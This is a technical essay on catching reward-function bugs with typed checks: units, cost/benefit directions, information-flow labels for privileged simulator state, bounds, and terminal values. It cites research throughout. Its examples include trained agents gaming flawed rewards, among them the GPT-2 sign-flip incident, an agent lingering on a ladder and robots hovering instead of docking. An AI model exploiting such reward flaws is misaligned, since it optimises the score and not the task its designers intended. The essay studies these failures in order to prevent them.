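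Once every term is in dollars, the checker cannot distinguish one cost from another. For the same reason, units alone would not have caught the mislogged costs in Gymnasium. The checker would also accept a reward that counts the same damage twice.

Some outcomes are hard to assign a reward. Breaking a traffic law can lead to a fine, time in court or even prison, and Knox and colleagues see no obvious way to convert between these. Rewarding each kilometre of progress also fails, because a taxi that always stops halfway gets the same average reward as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. The researchers would much prefer the second taxi for their own commutes.

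### Marking costs and benefits

Unit checking would not catch the sign error in the delivery robot's energy line, which adds 0.1 times the energy when it should subtract it. Minus five joules is still an amount in joules, so the rules of Danish and colleagues give a negated quantity the same unit as the original. Their tool did find a wrong sign in an exponent, in a weather-modelling program that converted grams to micrograms by multiplying by 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁶. That error changes the conversion factor, but a wrong sign in front of a term changes neither the factor nor the exponents.

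A separate type can record direction. The author declares each quantity as a benefit, meaning that more of it should raise the reward, or as a cost, meaning that more should lower it. The checker then applies a few rules:

- A minus sign turns a cost into a benefit and a benefit into a cost.
- Multiplying by a positive weight leaves the direction unchanged.
- Dividing 1 by a positive quantity reverses its direction.
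- Only quantities with the same direction can be added, and the final reward must be a benefit.

For the delivery robot, the declarations and three of the lines might look like this:

```
speed:     m/s,     benefit
distance:  metres,  cost
energy:    joules,  cost

r += 1.0 * speed       # accepted: a benefit
r += 1.0 / distance    # accepted: 1/cost is a benefit
r += 0.1 * energy      # rejected: adds a cost
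```

Suppose the motors use 2 joules per step. The faulty line then adds 0.2 per step when it should subtract 0.2. Over the 100 steps of a straight trip, the robot gains 20 when it should lose 20, a difference of four times the docking reward. The checker rejects the line before this happens if the author has declared energy as a cost. If the author has declared it as a benefit, the checker accepts the faulty line and rejects the correct one. The verdict is again *caught if declared*.

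A simulator's author can declare units once for everyone, but whether a quantity is a benefit or a cost depends on the task. Speed is a benefit for a delivery robot and a cost for a robot that should hold still. For some quantities, neither more nor less is always better. A robot that should travel at exactly 1 m/s needs a reward based on the difference between its speed and 1 m/s, with the size of that difference declared as a cost.

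Direction types also help when a cost function is reused as a reward. Motion planning and control theory usually minimise costs, and Knox and colleagues note that multiplying such a cost by −1 turns it into a reward. If someone imports a planner's cost function and forgets the −1, the checker rejects the code. Where a penalty's formula and its negative weight are in different files, as in Isaac Lab, the checker would have to read both.

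### A flipped sign in a language model's reward

A sign error of this kind occurred at OpenAI in 2019. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, were training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue a piece of text in a style that people liked. Human labellers chose the best of four continuations, and the team trained a second model on these choices to give each continuation y of a text x a score r(x, y). The full reward was

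R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)),

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the continuation, ρ(y|x) is the probability that the original model gives to it, and β is a positive weight. The subtracted term, known as the KL penalty, discourages the model from drifting away from the original, so it keeps the text natural.

While reorganising the code, the team introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. This alone would usually have produced gibberish, because it would also have turned the KL penalty into a reward for drifting away from natural text. But the bug flipped the sign of the KL penalty too, so the model in effect maximised −r − β log(π/ρ), which favoured natural language with the lowest scores. The instructions told labellers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt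 was innocuous. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem after it had finished. They suggested giving labellers a way to stop a training run, like the cord that Toyota factory workers can pull to halt production.

Direction types would have stopped the bug if the wrong sign was in the reward formula. If r is declared as a benefit and the log ratio as a cost, then −r is a cost, and the checker rejects a reward that contains it. Declarations are especially useful when programmers reorganise code, because they already exist from the version that worked. Jiang and Su make this point about unit labels, which stay valid when the code around them changes, as long as the data keep their meaning.

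But Ziegler and colleagues describe only the bug's effects, not the faulty line, so the wrong sign may have been outside the reward formula. If it was in the code that updates the model, types on the formula would not have caught it, and the language would have had to track whether each quantity should be raised or lowered all the way through training. The checker also cannot confirm that the scoring model's output really is a benefit. If a training mistake had caused that model to give high scores to bad text, the declaration would be false and the formula would still pass.

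The paper contains a small sign error. It defines the "loss" for training the scoring model as the average log probability of the labellers' choices. Training minimises a loss, but this quantity should go up, so the formula lacks a minus sign. The good results suggest that the code had the right sign. A language that requires every loss to be a quantity to minimise would reject the printed formula.

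The correct sign of a term can also depend on where the code uses it. According to *Lecture 10* of the RLHF Book, a textbook on training language models with human feedback, current practice often either drops the KL penalty or applies it directly in the loss with a small fixed weight. The penalty is subtracted from a reward but added to a loss, so a programmer who moves it from one to the other has to flip its sign. Direction types would catch the error if the programmer forgot.

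### Stating the sign twice

One objection to direction types is that an author who is wrong about a reward's sign can also declare the wrong direction. Formal checking can establish that code matches its specification, but the sign is part of the specification. Reading the formula carefully, or working through it on a whiteboard, might do just as well.

This is true of an author who misunderstands the task, but many sign errors are slips. An author who knows that energy is a cost can still type a plus sign. If the author states the direction separately, one slip produces a disagreement, which the checker reports. Jiang and Su similarly recommend labelling more variables than their tool needs, because the extra labels help expose labelling mistakes.

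Suppose an author gets the sign wrong in 1 of every 50 formulas and the direction wrong in 1 of every 50 declarations, and the mistakes are independent. The checker reports a disagreement in about 1 term in 25. Both the sign and the direction are wrong in only 1 term in 2,500. The checker misses these errors because a sign has only two possible values, so a wrong sign always matches a wrong direction.

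A simple test can protect a term like the energy line just as well. The author computes the reward for 1 joule and for 2 joules, with all else equal, and checks that the second is lower. Writing the test also makes the author state the direction a second time. For more complicated formulas, a few tests can miss a region where the direction reverses, while the type rules cover every input.

The benefit of either method depends on writing the two statements independently. If an author copies the formula's signs into the declarations, the two will always agree. They can also agree when a language model misreads the task and then writes both. The check is more useful if someone else writes the declarations from the task description, without looking at the formula.

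## Restricting which simulator variables a reward may read

The delivery robot's reward reads `sim.distance`, which relies on the dock's exact position. Only the simulator knows that position, but the code doesn't show this, because `sim.distance` looks just like `sim.speed`, which the robot can measure at its wheels. Simulator variables that the deployed robot cannot observe are called privileged state. A language could make authors declare which variables are privileged, and reject rewards that read them without permission.

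### Labelling each variable

Such a language could give every simulator variable one of three labels. *Observable* means the robot's own sensors will supply the value after deployment, and *simulation only* means they will not. *Undocumented* covers anything else the code can reach, such as the unlisted fields that some model-written rewards read. Undocumented should be the default label, and the language should never let rewards read variables with that label. Otherwise, a reward could read hidden state whenever someone forgot to label a variable.

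Each variable needs its own label because many robots can observe only part of their state. *POMDPs for Robotic Tasks with Mixed Observability* (Ong, Png and colleagues, 2009) represents the observable and hidden parts separately for this reason. The delivery robot, for example, can measure its speed and energy use but not the dock's exact position.

RDDL, a language for describing planning problems, already restricts rewards by kind of variable. RDDL users declare each variable as a constant, a state variable, an intermediate value, an observation or an action. According to pyRDDLGym's *RDDL Language Description*, the reward formula uses state variables, intermediate values and actions. The list omits observations, so RDDL's rule is nearly the opposite of the one a deployed robot would need.

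### Following a value through calculations

Checking only the variables a reward names can miss its use of hidden ones, because an author can compute a distance from the dock's hidden position, store it under a new name and use that. *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* (Sabelfeld and Myers, 2003) describes the same problem in computer security, where access control can stop a program from opening a file but cannot control what a permitted program does with the contents. Information-flow typing solves this by giving every value a label and working out the label of each result before the program runs.

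Smith, in *Principles of Secure Information Flow Analysis*, gives the rules for a language with two labels, one for secret values and one for public values. If hidden simulator variables take the place of secrets and the reward has to be public, the rules become:

- The result of a calculation is hidden if any of its inputs is hidden.
- The program cannot store a hidden value in an observable variable.
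- Code that runs only under a hidden condition cannot change an observable variable.

A program that passes these checks satisfies noninterference, which means that changing its secret inputs cannot change its public outputs. For a reward function, two simulator states with the same observable values therefore always produce the same reward. The checker establishes this for all states without running the simulator.

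Smith notes that programmers can label only the variables they care about and leave the checker to infer the rest. This works for intermediate results, but programmers still need to label the simulator's own variables. If the checker could assign a label to the dock's position, it could assign *observable* and accept the reward, just as a unit checker can accept any weighted sum if it can assign any units to the weights.

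### The dock-position line

In the delivery robot's reward, the declarations and the relevant lines might look like this:

```
robot_pos:    observable         # from wheel sensors
dock_pos:     simulation only
dock_switch:  observable         # pressed when docked
r:            observable

distance = length(dock_pos - robot_pos)   # hidden
r += 1.0 / distance                       # rejected
if distance < 0.05:
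    r += 10.0                             # rejected
if dock_switch:
    r += 10.0                             # accepted
```

The distance is hidden because one of its two inputs is hidden, so the checker rejects the line that adds 1/distance. It would reject the heading line for the same reason. The third rule applies to the first docking bonus because, although the bonus is a constant 10, whether the robot receives it depends on the hidden distance. The reward code could give the same bonus without using hidden state by reading a switch that the robot presses when it docks.

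The original code reads `sim.distance`, which the simulator computes internally. The checker would have to analyse the simulator's code as well, or the simulator's author would have to label `distance` as simulation only.

Taken literally, the rules would also reject rewards based on simulated sensors, because a simulator computes its camera images from the true state. *Privileged Sensing Scaffolds Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Springer and colleagues, 2024) includes a task in which a simulated gibbon swings between handholds. The task imitates imperfect sensors by adding random noise to the true joint angles and other state variables. Every reading therefore comes from hidden values, even though it represents something the robot could measure.

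The language needs an exception for sensor functions. Security languages have a similar exception, called declassification, which lets a programmer mark a secret value as public. Smith warns that this is risky but may be reasonable when the programmer is neither malicious nor incompetent. In a reward language, only the simulator's author should be able to declare a sensor function. If a declared sensor function called `camera_distance` returns the true distance, the declaration is false, but a reward that calls the function still passes the check.

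### Rewards needed only during training

Many rewards that read privileged state work as intended. A trained policy usually chooses actions from its observations and never computes the reward, so the reward can use information that the robot won't have after training. Hu and colleagues compare rewards to the labels in supervised learning, which specify the task and are present only during training. They also note that nearly all work that trains robots in simulation to act on sensor data uses privileged state in its rewards. Banning privileged state from rewards would reject most of this work.

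In the Blind Pick task, a robot arm has to find and lift a block using only touch and the position of its own gripper. The reward depends on the true distances between the gripper, the block and the goal. Trained with the Scaffolder method, the arm learned to sweep its workspace in a spiral until it touched the block. A language that let rewards read only what the arm can observe would have rejected this reward.

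Theoretical work often treats true-state rewards as normal too. *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines the reward as a function of the true state and the action. The agent can see the true state in training, but the goal is a policy that maximizes reward using only observations. On this view, the reward should measure what happened, whether or not the robot could see it. If the delivery robot's camera mistakes a poster for the dock, the robot would receive a camera-based reward for reaching the poster.

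### Rewards needed after training

The case for letting a reward read privileged state depends on nobody needing the reward after training. A robot that keeps learning after deployment needs a reward for each new experience. Lin, Baweja and Held (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, note that methods whose rewards need the simulator's true state cannot fine-tune a policy after deployment. Researchers can sometimes measure the true state on a real robot by putting motion sensors on door handles or tracking markers on objects, but this equipment is expensive, slow to set up, and especially hard to use with rope, cloth or food.

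Scoring a deployed robot raises the same problem. To compare the delivery robot's return in the building with its return in simulation, an operator needs the distance to the dock at every step. The robot's own sensors would not be enough to measure this, but the operator could survey the dock's position and track the robot with external cameras.

Some policies also use past rewards to choose actions, which can matter when an agent has several goals. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) gives an example in which an agent has two goals and its final score is the lower of the two totals. The first step gives 4 points to one of the goals at random, and the agent then chooses which goal receives another 4. An agent that sees the first reward can always choose the other goal and score 4. An agent that doesn't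 see it chooses wrongly half the time and scores 2 on average. The first agent therefore needs its rewards even after it has stopped learning.

Vamplew and Foale suggest training a model to predict the missing rewards. In the example, the model would predict the average first reward, 2 points for each goal, which doesn't help the agent make the second choice. But suppose the agent can also take a safe route that always gives 3 points to each goal. If it trains with the model's predictions from the start, it learns to take this safe route. If it trains with the true rewards and receives predictions only after deployment, it keeps using the riskier route and scores 2 on average. The designer therefore has to know before training whether the reward will be available after deployment.

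Information-flow typing can catch a deployed policy that reads a reward computed from hidden state, if it covers the policy's inputs as well as the reward. The checker would treat that reward as hidden too and reject the policy. Hu and colleagues separated hidden inputs from available ones by hand in a piano-playing task, where they listed the previous reward among the inputs available only in training.

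### Replacing the true state with an estimate

An author whose reward fails the check can replace the hidden value with an estimate, but this can make learning harder. Hu and colleagues tested this in Blind Pick by estimating the block's position from camera images and computing the reward from that estimate. The gripper sometimes hid part of the block, which made the estimates noisy. They trained on the estimated reward and scored every policy with the true one. The return of Scaffolder, the best method, fell from about 300 to about 200. All the other methods got worse too, and only Scaffolder could still lift the block reliably.

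The experiment covers one task and one kind of estimate, so the size of the drop may differ for other robots. The cameras were available only during training, so the deployed arm could not have computed even the estimated reward. A practical language would need a fourth label for laboratory instruments that can measure a real robot but will not be deployed with it.

Lin and colleagues found a case where training without the true state barely reduced performance. Their reward is positive only if the robot's current image exactly matches an image of the goal. Two camera images almost never match exactly, so for some past attempts the learning algorithm replaces the intended goal with the image the robot reached. It also balances positive and negative examples and discards failures that look like unrecognised successes. In three simulated tasks, including pushing a rope into a given shape, this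 method did nearly as well as training with the true state. It also worked on a real robot arm that had to reach a target position.

The exact match makes the reward very strict, which is useful. In a simple reaching task with randomly corrupted rewards, the agent could still learn when many successes counted as failures. Performance fell sharply when failures counted as successes, because the agent learned to repeat those failures. In the main experiments, agents trained with learned measures of image similarity also exploited states that scored well without reaching the goal.

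The method assumes that each image corresponds to a single true state. If two docks look identical, the delivery robot could earn the reward at the wrong one. A picture of the goal also doesn't show how much energy the robot used on the way.

A reward computed from an estimate of the simulator's state sometimes works better than one computed from the true state. In *Data-assimilated model-informed reinforcement learning*, Ozan, Nóvoa and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to calm a simulated chaotic system. The agent received an estimate of the system's state based on noisy sensor readings and an approximate model. The learning algorithm included a critic, a network that predicts future reward and guides changes to the policy. When the critic received the estimate but the reward came from the true state, any gap between the two states destabilised the critic's training, so the team computed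 the reward from the estimate as well.

Such a mismatch can arise if the delivery robot twice estimates that the dock is 2 m away, when the true distance is 1 m the first time and 4 m the second. The distance line gives a reward of 1 the first time and 0.25 the second, but the critic receives the same estimate both times, so it cannot predict the difference. If the reward also used the estimate, it would be 0.5 both times, which is easier to predict but wrong in both cases.

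Hu and colleagues dealt with the mismatch differently in their original tasks, keeping the true-state rewards and giving the critic the extra training sensors along with the information available to the policy. A language could support either solution by warning the author if the reward reads something that the critic does not receive. A warning is better than a rejection because the mismatch does not always prevent learning.

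### Declaring what the reward is for

Whether reading the dock's position is a flaw therefore depends on how people will use the reward. The author has to declare the purpose, and the checker can then choose the permitted variables:

| Declared purpose | What the reward may read |
|---|---|
| Training in simulation | Any documented variable |
| Training a real robot in a laboratory | The robot's sensors and the laboratory's instruments |
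| Learning after deployment | The robot's sensors |
| Scoring a deployed robot | The robot's sensors and any instruments on site |
| Helping the policy choose actions | The robot's sensors |

If a reward has several purposes, it may read only the variables that all of them allow. The verdict for the dock-position line is *caught if declared*, because the checker can catch it only if the dock's position is labeled correctly and the reward's purpose is declared correctly. If the author declares that the reward is only for training in simulation, the line passes, as it should. If someone later wants the robot to keep learning in the building, they have to change the declaration, and the checker then rejects the line.

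A real robot has no `sim.distance`, so a program whose reward reads it would crash there, but only after training, when changing the reward may mean training again. If the robot's software supplies an estimated distance under the same name, the code will run and compute a different reward from the one used in training.

Labels also can't guarantee that a permitted variable holds the right value. Sabelfeld and Myers note that a program can corrupt data by computing it incorrectly, and that ruling this out requires proving the program correct. For instance, the Ant robot's contact forces would have passed as observable while they were stuck at zero. A permitted value can also be out of date. If the delivery robot's camera updates its distance estimate every 0.5 seconds and the robot drives at 1 m/s, the reward can use a distance that is 0.4 m too long by the last step before an update. The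 label is correct in both cases, so these flaws are *not caught*. Finding them requires runtime checks, such as comparing the time of each reading with the current time.

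## Bounding reward terms

The distance line in the delivery robot's reward code divides 1 by the distance to the dock in metres. Even with the right units and a permitted input, this line adds 100 to the reward on a step that ends 1 cm from the dock, and 1,000 at 1 mm. A language that enforces bounds can reject the line using interval analysis, which calculates the range of a formula's possible results from the declared ranges of its inputs.

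### Carrying ranges through a formula

The checker applies one rule per operation. If x lies between a and b, and y lies between c and d:

- x + y lies between a + c and b + d.
- x − y lies between a − d and b − c.
- x × y lies between the smallest and the largest of ac, ad, bc and bd.
- 1/y lies between 1/d and 1/c, provided that the range of y does not include zero.

Computers round their results, so the checker rounds each lower limit down and each upper limit up.

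If the distance lies between 0 and 10 m, the division rule doesn't apply to 1/distance. The result is at least 0.1, but it has no upper limit and is undefined at zero, so the checker rejects the line. At zero, plain Python stops with an error, but the array libraries used for training usually give infinity, which makes the episode's return infinite. Adding 0.1 to the distance fixes the line. The divisor then lies between 0.1 and 10.1, and the term between about 0.099 and 10.

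The checker also rejects the line if the author declares no range, because it must then allow for every distance, including zero. The verdict is therefore *rejected*, although an author could avoid it by falsely declaring that the distance never falls below 5 cm. The original line would then pass with a supposed maximum of 20. The language can expose false ranges by comparing each reading with its declared limits during training. The 10 m upper limit is also doubtful, since the robot starts 10 m away and could drive in the wrong direction. A larger distance would only lower this term, but it would push a penalty proportional to distance past its limit.

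Bounds can also catch some unit errors. A heading error of up to 180 degrees gives a penalty of up to 90 per step, while the same error in radians gives at most 1.57. If the author declares that this penalty should never exceed 2, the checker rejects the line if it receives degrees.

### Rewards that stay between 0 and 1

A language can also supply building blocks whose ranges are known in advance. *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018) introduced a set of simulated control tasks whose rewards lie between 0 and 1. Many of them use a function called `tolerance()`, which returns 1 when a quantity is inside a target interval. Outside the interval it returns 0 or, if the programmer sets a margin, a value that falls smoothly with distance. Averages and products of numbers between 0 and 1 stay in that range, although sums can exceed it, so programmers can average or multiply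 terms without recalculating the limits.

The suite's bound on rewards is a convention that Python does not enforce. One family of tasks breaks it with an unbounded reward that is quadratic in the positions and motor commands. The benchmark set excludes that family.

The suite is still in use. *MuJoCo Playground* (Zakka, Tabanpour and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt most of its tasks for faster hardware, and *Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching* (2026) tests algorithms on both versions. But researchers often add terms whose values can fall outside the original range. *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (2026) adds a penalty to the suite's rewards equal to the sum of the motor commands' absolute values. For the suite's running cheetah, which has six motors with commands between −1 and 1, the penalty can reach 6 before weighting. Playground's own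 walking tasks combine bounded rewards for following a commanded speed with penalties on squared torque and similar quantities. Those penalties are bounded only if someone declares the motors' limits.

*Meta-World+*, the robotics benchmark whose rewards changed between versions, also uses bounded terms. It scores each geometric condition above 0 and up to 1, where 1 means satisfied. To require two conditions with scores a and b, it uses the Hamacher product, ab/(a + b − ab), which never exceeds the smaller score. Simple interval analysis would reject this formula because it treats each occurrence of a variable as independent, and so overestimates the divisor's range as −1 to 2, which includes zero. The same function passes when written as 1/(1/a + 1/b − 1). Both 1/a and 1/b are at least 1, so the divisor is at least 1 and the result is at most 1. Authors would not need to do this algebra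 if the language offered the product as a built-in operation with a known range.

*Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (Memery and Subr, 2026) presents a small language in which a language model writes reward programs for physics puzzles and pool shots. Each program reads a record of the whole simulation and returns a success flag and a score between 0 and 1. The score is the average over the program's clauses. Yes-or-no clauses count as 0 or 1, while clauses about distances and counts give partial credit, which the language keeps between 0 and 1. Across 100 pool scenes and 10 goals, a search for good shots succeeded more often with these scores than with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure.

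A bounded score can still rank shots badly. One printed program is for potting the 9-ball without touching a cushion. Its five clauses require that the cue ball curves around the black ball, that it then hits the 9-ball, that no ball rebounds from a cushion, that the 9-ball drops into the right pocket, and that the cue ball stops near a chosen point. A shot that meets every clause except potting the 9-ball scores 0.8. Where a direct shot is possible, one that pots the 9-ball without the curve scores at most 0.6, because it fails the first two clauses.

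### Limits on a step and limits on an episode

Memery and Subr's programs score a whole run once, so the limit of 1 applies to the entire episode, but the delivery robot receives its reward at every step. If it stops 1 cm from the dock, the repaired distance line adds 1/0.11, or about 9.1, per step. Two such steps earn more than the docking bonus of 10, and docking ends the episode. A robot that reaches this spot after 100 steps and stays there for the remaining 400 collects about 3,600 from this line.

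Discounting doesn't remove the problem. Arora, Marsal I Castan and colleagues (2026), in *SCoCaT*, prove a general version for tasks such as spacecraft docking. Suppose that hovering beside the goal gives a reward R at every step, and that entering the goal ends the episode and gives nothing. Hovering forever is worth

R + γR + γ²R + … = R/(1 − γ),

and entering the goal at any time forfeits the rest of this sum. For the delivery robot at γ = 0.99, the docking bonus would have to exceed about 900 to make docking the better choice.

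*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) recounts a 2018 experiment in which a trained agent behaved this way. The agent was playing the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where it had to climb a ladder to fetch a key and finish the level. Finishing the level ended the game, but a learned reward function kept rewarding the agent for being at the top of the ladder, so it stayed there indefinitely.

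### Comparing repeated rewards with the reward for finishing

To find such cases, a checker needs the step limit and a list of the rewards that the agent can receive only once. It multiplies the upper limit of every other term by the step limit and compares the result with the reward for finishing. With discounting, it multiplies by (1 − γᴴ)/(1 − γ) instead, where H is the step limit.

The table applies this to the delivery robot without discounting, assuming that the robot moves at no more than 2 m/s and uses at most 5 joules per step.

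| Line | Range per step | Most it can add in 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0 to 2 | 1,000 |
| Heading, in degrees | −90 to 0 | 0 |
| Energy, with the wrong sign | 0 to 0.5 | 250 |
| Distance, repaired | 0.099 to 10 | 5,000 |
| Time | −0.2 | −100 |
| Docking | 0 or 10, once | 10 |

The checker flags the speed, energy and distance lines. The speed line is a real flaw. Counting only the speed, time and docking lines, a robot that circles at 1 m/s until the step limit gets 400, while one that drives straight to the dock gets 90. The check also catches the wrong sign on the energy line, which could never add reward if it had the correct minus sign. The reward would pass only if the three flagged lines together stayed below 0.02 per step or the docking bonus exceeded 6,250. A limit on single steps would accept bonuses as small as 0.02 per step, the amount that overwhelmed one of the rewards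 Wang and colleagues examined.

Some designers already do this calculation by hand. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for High Level Character Control* (2020), an agent gets 1 for reaching its destination and loses 0.0005 per step. The designers chose a penalty close to 1 divided by the number of steps so the accumulated penalty would not outweigh the other rewards. A checker should examine lower limits because accumulated penalties can also make it worthwhile for an agent to end an episode early.

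The totals in the table are overestimates. The robot starts 10 m away, so it cannot collect 10 from the distance line on all 500 steps. A more exact total requires a model of how the robot moves. *Highly Incremental* (2026) gives rules for calculating the expected total reward of programs that contain random choices and `reward` statements, but a full physics simulator would be hard to write as such a program.

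A checker can also miss a problem if something outside the reward code changes the return. Arora and colleagues trained controllers with a safety method that scales down all future reward whenever the spacecraft breaks a constraint, for example by approaching too fast. Under their reward, hovering just outside the goal gave 99% as much per step as being inside it, so the reward alone slightly favoured the goal. But if the speed constraint stayed fully violated at the goal, the safety method would cut the goal's value to about 2.3% of the original, and hovering would be worth more.

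In simulation, controllers trained without the safety method spent at least a tenth of the episode at the goal in about half of their runs. With the method, the share of such runs fell to 0.4%. The researchers then added a separate reward of 1 for each step in the docking position, which the safety method did not scale down, and the share rose to nearly 100%. They also checked the total rewards. With 598-step episodes that reset after 100 steps in position, the reward for hovering had to be less than 0.64 per step, and it was at most 0.198.

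### Tasks where steady reward is the aim

This comparison gives false alarms for tasks with no finish. A walking robot, for example, should earn reward as long as it keeps walking. The control suite's tasks have no terminal states, and Tassa and colleagues run them for 1,000 steps, so a perfect agent scores about 1,000. A checker would flag every one of these tasks because they have no reward for finishing.

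Wang and colleagues had a similar problem with a test they applied during training, which flagged a reward function if the average reward was above 0.5 while the agent succeeded less than 20% of the time. The walking and running tasks have no success event, so the researchers had to disable the test there. The test may also have given false alarms on KeyCorridor, a grid task that has a success event. Average success on KeyCorridor was 100% in three reruns without the test and 71% in three with it, although results on this task varied widely between reruns.

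The author can prevent these false alarms by declaring whether the task is to finish something or to keep something going. Other tasks require the agent to reach a state and stay there. *Meta-World+* multiplies its scores by 10 because agents trained better with this scale than with a maximum of 1 per step, and *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) runs the benchmark's tasks for 500 steps. An agent could so collect up to about 5,000, as much as the delivery robot's distance line allows. This large total is not a flaw, because the agent must satisfy all the conditions to earn the full reward. For such tasks, the checker should compare the reward per step at the goal with the reward per step elsewhere.

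Hovering is therefore rated *caught if declared*. The repaired distance line passes if the author declares the delivery as an ongoing task.

### What clipping hides

The quickest way to satisfy a bound is to clip the term, replacing every value beyond a limit with the limit. Clipping can help learning. *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023) found that a standard learning algorithm did better with clipped rewards than without, and that several techniques for stabilising training recovered most of the difference when rewards were not clipped.

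But clipping removes the differences between outcomes beyond the limit. If the author clips the original distance line at 10, the robot gets 10 per step anywhere within 10 cm of the dock, so moving closer no longer increases the reward. The repaired line gives about 5.3 at 9 cm and 9.1 at 1 cm. The control suite's cheetah gets a reward equal to its speed divided by 10 m/s, clipped to between 0 and 1. It earns 1 for running at 10 or 15 m/s and 0 for standing still or running backwards.

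Clipping the total reward can weaken terms that matter. In Playground's walking tasks, Zakka and colleagues add up all the weighted terms, including a penalty for ending the episode by turning upside down, then raise any negative total to zero. The penalty can therefore cancel at most the other reward from that step, however large its weight, although the robot also loses the reward it could have earned later.

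A smooth function can limit a term while preserving more of the differences that clipping removes. Some versions of `tolerance()` approach zero without reaching it, so a robot far from its target still gets slightly more reward for moving closer. Other versions reach zero at the margin and stay there, so, as with clipping, a robot beyond the margin gets no extra reward for moving closer until it crosses the margin.

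Any well-defined formula also passes the bound check once the author clips it. The differences in reward that clipping removes are *not caught*, because every clipped value is within the limits. But the checker has already calculated the range before clipping, so it could warn the author that the clip takes effect whenever the robot is within 10 cm of the dock.

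## Requiring an explicit value for every way an episode can end

The delivery robot's reward gives 10 for docking, but its author wrote no line for collisions, which has the same effect as giving them a value of zero. Whether zero is good or bad depends on what the robot receives at every other step.

With only the time and docking lines, the robot loses 0.2 per step, so docking after 100 steps returns −20 + 10 = −10, while driving into a wall at step 5 returns −1. Crashing therefore returns more than docking unless the collision has a value below −9. This is termination bias, in which an agent that loses reward at each step has a reason to end the episode early. Adding the speed line creates survival bias, in which an agent that gains reward at each step has a reason to avoid the end. As the bound calculations showed, circling until the step limit then returns more than docking.

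Reinforcement learning theory treats an episode that ends as continuing forever in an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave and which gives zero reward. If a task never ends, adding a constant c to every reward adds c/(1 − γ) to the return of every policy, so the policies' ranking stays the same. If the episode ends after n steps, the constant adds only c(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ), which depends on n. Adding 0.3 to the reward for every step would turn the robot's time penalty of 0.2 into a bonus of 0.1, which would give it a reason to keep driving where it previously had a reason to crash.

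Some designers deliberately give zero reward after an episode ends. *DeepMimic* (2018) trains simulated characters to copy recorded movements and ends the episode when a character falls, so the character earns nothing for the remaining time. This discourages falling because the other steps give positive reward, and the Ant's health bonus works the same way. When steps give negative reward, however, the zero can encourage the agent to end the episode early. In *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019), a pendulum task without a bonus for staying alive gained extra local optima, including one where the agent ended the episode as soon as it could.

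### Evidence from imitation learning

In most tasks, the effect of ending an episode is hard to separate from the rest of the reward. Researchers have isolated it in imitation learning, where an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations. In GAIL, an imitation learning method, a discriminator network estimates the probability D that an action came from the expert rather than the agent. The agent's reward is often −log(1 − D), which is always positive, or log D, which is always negative. Both formulas rise with D, so they rank single actions in the same order.

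In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) showed how much the sign of the reward matters. They used the positive formula with an untrained discriminator that always output 0.5, so every step earned the same positive reward whatever the agent did. On Hopper, a one-legged robot whose episode ends if it falls, the agent still reached about a third of the expert's score without any demonstrations. On tasks where a robot arm had to reach or push a block, the positive formula failed completely, even with a trained discriminator and 600 demonstrations.

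In a three-state example of the failure, the expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. Another agent goes back from state 2 to state 1 once before finishing. With a fully trained discriminator, the reward is about 0.30 for moving from 1 to 2, about 0.48 for moving to the goal, and about 0 for moving back. At γ = 0.99, the expert's return is 0.77 and the other agent's is 1.06.

Kostrikov and colleagues corrected this by learning a reward for the absorbing state, r(s_a), and counting it at every step after the end. The return from the final step T becomes

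R_T = r(s_T, a_T) + γ r(s_a) + γ² r(s_a) + … = r(s_T, a_T) + γ r(s_a)/(1 − γ).

With this correction, the arm quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations. Someone writing a reward by hand can use the same formula to choose a terminal value. At γ = 0.99, a reward of −0.1 at every step after a collision equals one extra reward of −9.9 at the collision. Kostrikov and colleagues found that computing the sum directly made training less stable than learning it step by step, but *RAPID* (2025), which trains drones to fly fast around obstacles, found direct calculation more stable.

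*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes two tests for this bias. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state that ends the episode. Every step gives +1 in one test and −1 in the other. Two implementations of GAIL matched the expert in the +1 test but did worse than random in the −1 test. A third implementation succeeded in the −1 test and failed in the +1 test. Someone who ran only one test could have mistaken a biased implementation for a good one.

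The bias still appears in current work. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) warns that robots with positive learned rewards may prolong an episode to collect more reward and never finish the task. It proposes subtracting the maximum possible reward from every step's reward, so that all rewards are negative. A language that enforces bounds would already have computed this maximum. But the subtraction is safe only if success is the only way to end the episode. It would give the delivery robot an incentive to collide, because a collision also ends the episode.

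*Arrive and Survive* (2026) describes a related bias in a method that learns to reach goals without a hand-written reward. The method learns from states the agent visited later in the same episode. If a failure ends the episode, only the states before the failure can serve as examples, and the method overestimates the agent's ability to reach its goals. The overestimate grows as the failure gets closer. A checker that reads reward code could not catch this bias, because the method has no such code.

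### Several endings with one value

A single absorbing state cannot distinguish a good ending from a bad one. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, tested this in a room with four coloured doors. Opening any door ended the episode, but only the red one completed the task. Agents trained with the absorbing-state correction succeeded in 26% of trials, about the rate expected from choosing a door at random.

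Jena and colleagues proposed a "neutral" reward, log D − log(1 − D), which is positive for actions that look like the expert's and negative for others. It raised the success rate to 97%. The always-negative formula reached 93%, so termination bias had little effect in this task. These results come from only three training runs per method.

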